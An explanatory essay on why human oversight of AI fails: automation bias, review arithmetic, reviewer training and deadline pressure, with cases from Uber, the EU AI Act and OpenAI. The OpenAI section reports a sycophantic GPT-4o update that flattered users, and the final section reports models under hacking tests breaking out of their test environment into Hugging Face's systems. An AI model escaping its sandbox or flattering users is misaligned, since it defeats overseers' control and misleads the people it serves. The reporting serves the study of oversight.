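# Why human oversight of AI fails in organisations: untrained reviewers, skipped checks and the expectation of perfection

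## What human oversight of AI involves and how its failures are measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of having people check an AI system's work and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals ask radiologists to confirm what software has found in a scan, courts ask lawyers to vouch for filings that a chatbot helped to draft, and companies that build AI models ask staff to test them before release. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. On their account, an organisation has to assign people to oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. An oversight programme is the set of people, rules, tools and records that an organisation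 uses to check and correct an AI system. Both the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work, may run one.

Such programmes combine three activities. The most familiar is reviewing single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects a mistake in an AI-generated report on one patient. The second is monitoring a running system for patterns that no single output reveals. For example, a hospital's safety officer might track whether a scan-reading tool has grown less accurate since it was installed. The third is approving a system before anyone uses it. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes how a technology division in New York's state courts approves AI tools for judges and staff. The division's approval means that a product is technologically safe, but not necessarily that it suits a particular legal task.

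In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says that oversight of a live system may be the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. It also warns that deployers and the people affected by a system may wrongly assume that human operators will always catch whatever goes wrong.

A reviewer is a person assigned to check an AI system or its outputs, with the authority to reject them. A checkpoint is a point where work must stop until someone completes a specified review. New York's courts adopted a model rule in 2026 that creates a checkpoint for court filings. Where a judge applies the rule, signing a filing certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed any AI-assisted material. An override is a reviewer's decision to replace or reject the AI's output.

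Overseers need real authority to override an AI system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct (including the ability to keep paying attention), and the intention to reduce the risk. The EDPS gives a British example in which the power was missing. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The EU's AI Act now addresses part of this problem by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority (Langer,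 Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*).

### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, even against other evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks a misspelling that the spell-checker did not underline. In a commission error, people follow a wrong suggestion without verifying it or despite contradictory information, as when a writer accepts the spell-checker's wrong replacement for a correct word.

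Skitka measured both in a simulated flying task with 80 students. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. On six of the 100 events the aid stayed silent, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of those six, and only one student followed none. Overall, though, the aid raised correct responses from about 84 in 100 to about 89. A deployer that looked only at the total would have correctly concluded that the aid helped, but would not have seen that students with the aid did much worse than unaided students when it failed. The unaided group was needed to show this, because people miss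 some events even without automation.

Medical software produces a similar pattern. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Participants made omission errors when alerts were missing and commission errors when alerts were false. The effect also occurs in work without fast-moving screens or alarms. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it.

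Writing on law and medicine also uses "omission" and "commission" to classify the mistakes in an AI-drafted document. An omission is a fact that the draft leaves out, and a commission is something false that it contains. The distinction matters for reviewers because, as Williams points out, a lawyer can check a citation against the record, but nothing in a draft shows which precedent it fails to mention. To find the missing precedent, the lawyer has to do the research again. From here on, "omission error" and "commission error" refer only to the reviewer's mistakes.

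Reviewers can also make a false override, which means overriding an output that was right. Sterz and colleagues attribute false overrides to low trust in the system or overconfidence in one's own ability. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and having the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

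### The arithmetic of catching errors

Two quantities describe how much a programme catches. Coverage is the share of AI outputs that a reviewer in fact examines. It can be low by design, since monitoring may take in every output or only selected samples, as Langer and colleagues observe, or it can be low because people skip reviews that the rules require. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs among those examined that the reviewer corrects. Together with the volume of work and the quality of the AI, they give a simple product:

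errors caught = outputs × error rate × coverage × catch rate

In a hypothetical case, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. Reviewers examine 90% of the outputs and so see 180 of the errors. With a catch rate of 60%, they correct 108 errors and leave 92 of the original 200. If coverage falls to 60% and the catch rate stays the same, they correct only 72 and leave 128. If coverage stays at 90% and the catch rate rises to 80%, they correct 144 and leave 56.

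A catch rate of 60% is a realistic or even optimistic assumption. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how often clinicians notice missing information. In one study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues treat as an optimistic upper bound. In another study, on an easier task, twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words, averaging 61.8%.

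The calculation so far leaves out correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn. Of the 9,800 correct outputs, reviewers examine 8,820. If they overturn 2% of the 8,820 they examine, they introduce about 176 errors, which is more than the 108 they caught.

| Illustrative case | Errors caught | Errors left | New errors from false overrides | Wrong outputs after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
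| 90% coverage, 60% catch rate | 108 | 92 | 176 | 268 |
| 60% coverage, 60% catch rate | 72 | 128 | 118 | 246 |
| 90% coverage, 80% catch rate | 144 | 56 | 176 | 232 |

Every reviewed case in the table ends with more wrong outputs than no review at all. Cutting coverage from 90% to 60% even improves the total, because reviewers who do net harm do less of it when they see fewer cases. The general condition is short. Review removes more errors than it adds only if

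error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × false override rate

Coverage appears on both sides and cancels out. With a 2% error rate and a 60% catch rate, reviewers must wrongly override fewer than about 1.2% of the right outputs they examine to correct more errors than they introduce. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, the limit would be 6.7%, and at an error rate of 0.5% it would be 0.3%. A better AI system therefore leaves reviewers less room for false overrides, since nearly every output they examine is right and almost any habit of overturning outputs will do damage.

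This is why measuring review takes two rates. Williams names them as how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, goes a step further and asks what lies behind the two rates. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models in the overseer's role, explains its two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the overseer can tell flawed work from sound work. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a problem the overseer wants before rejecting something. In the standard form of the theory,

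d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The reviewers in the example, with rates of 60% and 2%, have a d′ of about 2.3. Suppose their manager tells them to be more suspicious and the catch rate climbs to 80%. If their ability to see errors has not changed, d′ stays at 2.3 and the false override rate has to rise to about 7%. They now catch 36 more errors than before and overturn about 630 right outputs, up from 176. Reviewers who had learned to recognise the errors better could reach the same 80% with false overrides still at 2%. A report of the catch rate alone would show the same improvement for both groups.

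Low sensitivity can result from missing information rather than from any fault of the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, point out that reviewers can notice and correctly interpret relevant cues only if those cues are available. For example, a reviewer who sees a risk score without the records behind it has little basis for spotting an error.

The product describes real programmes imperfectly. It counts all errors equally, but a missed brain haemorrhage is worse than an unnecessary second scan, so a hospital may reasonably accept several false overrides for each serious error caught. Its terms also affect one another, because reviewers who must cover more outputs in the same hours have less time for each, and the catch rate may fall as coverage rises. The other two activities of oversight, approval before release and monitoring, affect the product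 mainly through the error rate. Approval can stop a poor system from producing outputs at all, and monitoring can prompt a repair.

Organisations can easily count overrides, but they cannot work out the catch rate from that count. In the example, reviewers make about 284 overrides in 9,000 examined outputs, a little over 3%, which could look like diligence. To learn that most of those overrides were mistakes, an organisation needs an independent check of the right answers, or seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases to measure or train reviewers. Often nobody has done this work. Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI record how often particular tools fail, but not how severe the failures are or how likely people are to detect them.

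### Two standards of success

An organisation that has all the rates must still decide what to compare them with. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that human oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone.

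A programme can meet either standard and fail the other. In the illustrative case, the AI alone is right 98% of the time, and review with false overrides lowers this to about 97.3%. If the same reviewers would be right 95% of the time without AI, the combination is more accurate than the reviewers alone but less accurate than the AI alone. With a weaker system that is right 70% of the time, reviewers who would be right 90% of the time alone might follow enough of its bad suggestions to lower their accuracy to 80%. Review would then improve on the AI's accuracy, but the organisation would do better without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues observed both patterns among physicians judging heart sounds, depending on how reliable the AI was at the time.

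The relevant comparison depends on the decision. An organisation that could let the AI run without review needs to know whether its reviewers improve on the AI alone. An organisation deciding whether to bring AI into work that people already do well needs to know whether they do better with it than without it. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal, synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either one alone.

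### Four explanations of failure

Explanations of why oversight fails concern different measures. One is that reviewers lack training, which lowers the catch rate and, where they distrust good outputs, raises the rate of false overrides. Another is urgency, which lowers coverage when people skip checks and the catch rate when they shorten them. A third is that leaders expect perfection too soon, so they plan for an error rate of zero from the start and make no provision for the errors that occur. The most pessimistic explanation is that human review cannot do what organisations ask of it, however well they run it, because training and time cannot raise the catch rate far enough and the number of outputs can outgrow what people can examine.

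## The view that reviewers are not trained for the work

Automation takes over the routine part of a job and leaves people with the part that engineers could not automate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this makes training more important, and that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training their operators. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft. A later retrospective, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits the paper with a profound influence on how people think about automation.

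Bainbridge argued that an operator who once controlled a process by hand, and has since watched a computer do it, may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they often use. They also gain such knowledge mainly by trying things and seeing whether they work, which a person who only watches has little chance to do. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest. She added that the first operators of automated plants still had the skills they had learned as manual operators, but that their successors would never have learned them.

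The same reasoning applies to reviewing AI outputs, where the rare event is an error. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 outputs a day. If 2% are wrong, the reviewer encounters one error a day, and if 0.5% are wrong, one every four days. If the errors fall into ten equally common kinds, a given kind turns up about every 10 working days in the first case and every 40 in the second. Reviewers also learn only from the errors they find out about, so if they catch 60%, they learn nothing from the other 40% unless somebody later traces those mistakes back to them. Reviewers therefore get less practice as the AI system improves, and the organisation has to provide it another way.

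Bainbridge argued that people who learn about a process only in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably neither understand much of it nor remember it. She proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was unrealistic, giving them a simulator. Simple pictures are enough to teach some kinds of fault, but faults that develop over time require a simulator that shows the changes. Operators cannot rehearse unforeseen faults on a simulator, so they also need training in general strategies for working out what is wrong. Written procedures cannot cover unforeseen faults either, and Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

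The EDPS cites Air France Flight 447 as an example of insufficient training. In 2009, ice on the aircraft's speed sensors interrupted its airspeed readings, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots had to fly by hand. They did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the pilots lacked adequate training to handle such a situation without automation.

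### Four kinds of preparation

An "untrained" reviewer may lack any of several things, and a single course will not supply them all.

The most basic thing a reviewer needs is knowledge of the subject. Someone with no medical background cannot reliably judge a chatbot's answer about drug doses, however carefully they read it. Other reviewers know the subject well but not how the particular system fails. A radiologist may read scans expertly without knowing that the hospital's software tends to miss one type of small bleed. Even a radiologist who knows about that weakness needs practice in spotting it, which comes from working through many examples and learning soon afterwards which judgements were right. Finally, reviewers who notice an error need to know how much doubt justifies rejecting an output, how to reject it in the software, and whether their manager will support the decision.

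The last of these is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with detecting errors. The catch rate counts only the errors that reviewers correct, so it is itself a product:

catch rate = share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors overridden

If reviewers notice 80% of the errors they examine and override 75% of those, the catch rate is 60%. Practice that raised the share noticed to 90% would lift the catch rate only to 67.5%, whereas making reviewers willing to override 90% of the errors they already notice would lift it to 72%. Guidance on overriding also affects false overrides, since reviewers who have no rule for how much doubt justifies an override will each choose their own.

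AI literacy training teaches in general terms what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to check their output. At most, it gives reviewers part of what they need to know about how a system fails. A lawyer who learns that chatbots invent citations will know to look up every case in a draft. But the course does not teach law, and it cannot teach a benefits officer which applicants the office's own scoring tool tends to misjudge, because that depends on the tool, its data and the people it is used on. The course usually has none of the system's real errors for people to practise on, and it does not teach the rules for overriding the system, which each employer sets for itself. An organisation could train all its staff this way and still have reviewers who are unprepared in most of these respects.

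### Contract workers who rate AI answers

Developers pay large numbers of contract workers to rate their chatbots' answers, and these workers often lack knowledge of the subject. In 2023 Bloomberg reported on people who rated answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot. OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked* reproduces a passage describing workers without specific expertise assessing answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Documents Bloomberg obtained showed convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes. Bloomberg interviewed workers at two contractors, Appen and Accenture, and some raters reportedly earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

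At the shortest deadline, three minutes an answer, a rater would get through 20 answers an hour and earn about 70 cents for each at the lowest wage. A pharmacist might well be able to confirm a dose in that time, but the deadline is far tighter for a rater with no medical background, who has to find a reliable source and work out whether it applies to the patient in the question. Lack of knowledge and lack of time are hard to separate here because each makes the other worse.

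Google later used another contractor, GlobalLogic, for work on Bard's successor, Gemini. GlobalLogic's raters were at first told to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in its subject, such as coding or mathematics. Android Authority, citing TechCrunch, reported in late 2024 that raters no longer had this instruction. Letting raters skip prompts lowers coverage but leaves the remaining answers with people who can judge them. Coverage rises when the instruction is removed, but the additional reviews may catch few errors because the reviewers do not know the subject.

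The Guardian returned to these workers in September 2025, in an article that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. The article's headline describes thousands of "overworked, underpaid" people, and its opening is about a technical writer from Texas whom a recruiter approached about a vaguely titled writing job. GlobalLogic's raters in the United States earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, and one of them described the group as people with expertise. The problem is therefore partly how work is assigned. A good technical writer can judge whether an answer is clear but may be poorly equipped to check its chemistry.

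Google disputed how much the ratings matter. A spokesperson quoted by Futurism said that raters help the company measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, approving a wrong medical answer does not send it to a patient, but it does make the system look more accurate than it is, which could mislead whoever decides whether to release or repair it. The reporting describes working conditions, mostly from the workers' side, and does not establish how many wrong answers raters let through.

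### Officials who work with risk scores

Public bodies have assigned oversight to people who knew their own field but had little training in using the tool. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person could get. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had insufficient training, excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when and how to override it. The way the system presented its results also made them hard to assess in individual cases. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

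Training could have helped these advisers recognise a wrong category, but it would not have given them time to look for one. Even a trained adviser cannot correct an error if their manager forbids overrides. The Polish case therefore supports the view that reviewers are unprepared, but it does not show that training alone would have fixed the programme.

Since 2010, authorities in the Basque Country have used a risk scale called EPV-R to estimate how likely a person is to commit severe violence against a partner. Its developers made it for police officers, and judges later began to use it too. The EDPS, drawing on an academic study, says that police and judges reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores and were unsure how much weight to give them. They sometimes followed the recommendation without evaluating it critically. Judges have experience weighing evidence, but they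 cannot learn from that experience how often a "low risk" score is wrong.

### The trained operator in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is much harder to explain by a lack of instruction. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

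NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not built it to anticipate people crossing outside a marked crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but it was designed to delay emergency braking for one second so that the operator could act. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding.

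Uber had trained this operator in a programme that lasted at least three weeks and combined classroom teaching with driving on a closed course, where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians crossing without warning. Trainees learned about the system's limitations and how to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, and then spent a week on public roads with a mentor. The operator had also attended refresher classes and had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB concluded that her knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash.

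She had received all four kinds of preparation to some degree, but her attention failed. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it seldom fails. The agency found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective countermeasures.

Uber also supervised its operators poorly. Cameras inside the cars filmed them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and gave the other nine remedial training. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash before that crash. About five months earlier Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.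 A second person might have seen the pedestrian or discouraged the operator from watching her phone.

The case still supports training, but in different subjects and for different people. Uber's head of operations also served as its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. Training for that role might have led the company to consider how an operator's attention would hold up on the seventieth trip around the same loop. After the crash, Uber introduced at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation for operators, which covered distraction and fatigue. It also put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Because the company made these changes together, we cannot tell from this case how much the new training contributed.

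Treating training as the standard remedy also carries a risk. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes a problem bigger, to their own field's reliance on training and other remedies. Uber's handling of phone use suggests how this can happen. The company retrained or dismissed individual offenders, treating each lapse as a personal failing. It did not change a job in which such lapses were likely, and it may have been too confident in its safeguards.

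### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains three duties that bear on training. Article 4 concerns AI literacy and applies to developers (the Act calls them providers) and deployers of AI systems generally. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

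Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns design. Developers must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent, trained overseers with authority, and to support them. Neither article specifies what the training must cover or how long it must last.

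The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but changes when they apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the delay to the high-risk rules as the regulation's most consequential change.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
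| Article 4 | Developers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent, trained people with authority | The same dates as Article 14 |

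Article 4 originally required organisations to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers said that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller companies. The Commission now has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, has to adopt recommendations.

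For oversight, the delay to Article 26 probably matters more than the softer wording of Article 4. General literacy would not fully prepare a reviewer, whereas Article 26 requires training for the people who do the overseeing. It was due to apply to Annex III uses on 2 August 2026 but has been delayed by 16 months. Until then, Article 4 is the only one of the three duties that applies.

Even after the new dates, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will come under them only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using an older hiring tool without ever coming under this duty to train its reviewers. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. For regulated products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 where other EU law gives equivalent protection.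 It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital using AI in a medical device will still have to assign trained people to oversee it.

### What reviewer training should contain

The EDPS provides detail that the Act leaves out. It advises organisations to teach operators how the particular system works, what it can and cannot do, and how to respond to at least the most common failures. It also advises showing them sample cases in which the system's recommendations were wrong. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Later trials with physicians tested this finding more stringently.

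The EDPS also says operators should know the procedure for approving or rejecting an output, the tools for taking back control, and the purpose of their review, including which mistakes matter most. Those mistakes differ between fraud checks at a bank and breast cancer screening. Where a task has no objectively right answer, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, operators need criteria for a good decision. The EDPS also wants training to vary with what people already know.

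The training the EDPS describes is much closer to what Bainbridge asked for than a general course is, but it is less demanding about practice. The EDPS does not say how long the training should be or how often to repeat it. Bainbridge's argument implies that reviewers will forget a single set of examples studied at the start, because they may go weeks without meeting those errors in a reliable system. An update to an AI system can also remove some of the errors that reviewers have learned to recognise and introduce new ones, so the examples need replacing as the system changes.

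Training of this kind also depends on the reviewer already knowing the subject. The EDPS treats expertise separately, as part of the operator's profile, and says that effective oversight of a system that reads MRI scans or scores mortgage applicants may require expertise in radiology or finance. A short course cannot provide that expertise, so an organisation that needs it has to assign reviewers who already have it and send each output to someone qualified to judge it.

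## The view that urgency removes the checks

Even expert reviewers can't catch mistakes in work that goes out before they have looked at it. People who blame urgency for failed oversight argue that organisations usually know which checks they should make, but skip those that threaten a deadline.

Urgency is likely to cut into checks because testing usually comes near the end of a project, so delays in any earlier stage shorten it unless somebody moves the release date. Suppose a company plans 12 weeks of development and four weeks of testing. If development overruns by 25%, it takes 15 weeks, and with a fixed release date the testing time falls by 75%, from four weeks to one.

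Incentives push the same way. A manager who postpones a release can see what the delay costs, but if the check finds nothing, the delay looks like a waste. In a simple model, a check is worth its delay if

p × q × H > D

where p is the chance of a serious fault, q the chance that the check finds it, H the harm that finding it would prevent, and D the cost of the delay. With a 2% chance of a fault, a 50% chance of finding it and a harm of $100 million, the check prevents an average of $1 million in harm, so it is worth a delay that costs $600,000. But if half of the harm would fall on customers or other companies, the developer itself saves only $500,000 on average and has a financial reason to skip the check. Competition strengthens that reason, because a rival that releases first may take customers and so raises D.

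This argument explains failures that a lack of training cannot, since a fixed deadline gives a specialist no more time than a beginner. It also implies that skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. If a company delays an urgent security repair to run a full round of tests, the delay may do more harm than the tests prevent.

### Four ways a checkpoint fails

Urgency can defeat a checkpoint in four ways. People can skip the check, so that piece of work gets no coverage. They can shorten it, which keeps coverage the same on paper but tends to lower the catch rate. They can do it after the output has already taken effect. Or they can do it properly and then overrule the result.

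| What happens to the check | Effect | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Nobody examines the work | No review, or a waiver |
| Shortened | Reviewers notice fewer errors | A completed review that may look like a full one |
| Done after the fact | Reviewers find errors that have already done harm | A review dated later than the release |
| Overruled | Reviewers notice a problem and the work goes ahead anyway | An objection followed by approval, if anyone wrote the objection down |

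A late check can catch every error and still prevent little. If a system produces 1,000 outputs a day, 2% of them wrong, and reviewers work a week behind, about 140 errors have taken effect before anyone looks at them. The record of an overruled check is also misleading, because the reviewers noticed the problem but somebody else decided to ignore it.

The four failures need different remedies. Software that blocks a release until a reviewer signs can stop people from skipping or postponing the check, but a reviewer can still sign after two minutes, and a senior manager can still order the release over the reviewer's objection.

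### How an exception becomes the habit

Most skipped checks do no visible harm, because most of the work was already right. Suppose a check before release would stop a serious fault in one release out of 50. A team that skips it ten times has about an 82% chance of meeting no serious fault (0.98¹⁰). The team may well conclude that the check was unnecessary, although the risk in the next release is still 2%. Ten good releases are weak evidence of safety, because even if 26% of releases had a serious fault, a run of ten without one would happen about one time in 20.

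The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this kind of drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that exploded in January 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals of the booster rockets after several earlier flights. Each of those shuttles had returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that nobody had to decide to be reckless, because each decision departed only slightly from the one before.

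Schedules can make an exception permanent. Once a team has squeezed a month of testing into a week, planners know a week is possible and may allow only a week next time. Restoring the full month then looks like a delay that someone has to justify, even though a month was the original standard.

### Release tests at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

An unusual amount is known about how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, handles checks under deadline pressure, because many of its staff have spoken to reporters and it has published some accounts itself. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It also drew up a Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon.

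GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the framework's first big test. The Washington Post reported that testers compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, despite complaints from employees. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three people who described these events to the newspaper said the company had "basically failed at the process".

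A member of the preparedness team agreed that the timing had been squeezed but said that one week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had evaluators in several cities ready to start. In April, it had also agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

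Because of the fallback, a bad result could still have changed what the company released, even with the launch date fixed. But the fallback could help only if the testers found the problem in time, and the internal board that reviewed their results also had limited time. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, but they objected to how OpenAI treated its new procedure. The Post's report does not identify any danger that the testers missed.

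OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company's safety report on the model, appeared on 8 August, about three months after the launch. Under the rule it describes, OpenAI may deploy only models rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards. OpenAI had done the testing before the release, but outsiders could not read this account of it until August.

A company spokesperson denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. The preparedness team member recalled the reaction inside the company as "Let's not do it again." But in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting even less time. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators had days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI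 accelerates AI development* reports that people involved in testing the o3 model said the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources. Sources attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

These reports fit the pattern of an exception becoming a habit, though they rely mainly on unnamed sources and concern different models. The lost months may have mattered, because a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, according to Windows Central.

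As a rough calculation, suppose testers need 60 days on average to discover a particular danger and have the same chance of finding it each day. They would find it about 95% of the time in 180 days but only 11% of the time in seven. If better tools made the search ten times faster, the average would fall to six days, and a week of testing would succeed about 69% of the time. OpenAI's defence depends on such an improvement, because it pointed to automated tests when it insisted that safety was still a priority. The reports give no figure for how much faster those tests found problems. One discovery from the GPT-4 tests also does not show how long the same search would have taken in 2025.

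OpenAI also mentioned testing "near final" versions of its models. Testing an unfinished version gives testers more time, but they may miss a fault that the last changes introduce.

Elsewhere, reviews have reportedly been cut much further, to seconds for some insurance claims and military targets. Experiments on time pressure measure how such rushing affects accuracy.

### The update that testers doubted

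On 25 April 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that its testers had expressed reservations about. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

OpenAI had put the update through several checks. Automated tests measured the model's behaviour and its abilities in areas such as mathematics and coding. Expert staff who knew the company's standards for model behaviour also talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated test results were good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the expert staff said that it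 felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

This check was overruled, although the testers' warning was vague. They worried about changes in tone and style, and none had explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It already tested for deception and for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but mostly to track progress, and a poor result did not automatically block a launch.

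The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over its human testers (Willison, 2025). The favourable user reaction was also weaker evidence than it appeared. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI lists the same kind of rating among its A/B test measures. The test may therefore have partly measured how well the model had learned to win approval, which was the fault the human testers had sensed.

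OpenAI says it launched the update because users responded positively, and it doesn't mention a deadline. The episode is therefore better evidence that human testers lacked the authority to stop a release than that time ran out. Urgency may still have played a part, since OpenAI could have held the update back while it investigated what felt wrong. It had expected a fairly subtle change, which gives people less reason to wait.

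Monitoring after the release caught the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But in the meantime, ChatGPT's users had served as the testers. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, as reasons to block future launches, even when the evidence was a human impression and the other measures looked good.

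### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models when they broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The organisational question is what people at OpenAI knew beforehand and why the tests continued.

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers said that the company added no security measures in response, according to the report as republished by DT Next. Two employees also said that staff had raised such concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed them or acted too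 slowly each time. The account draws partly on messages between the employees and executives, which the Times had seen.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that it needed to move faster on security and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

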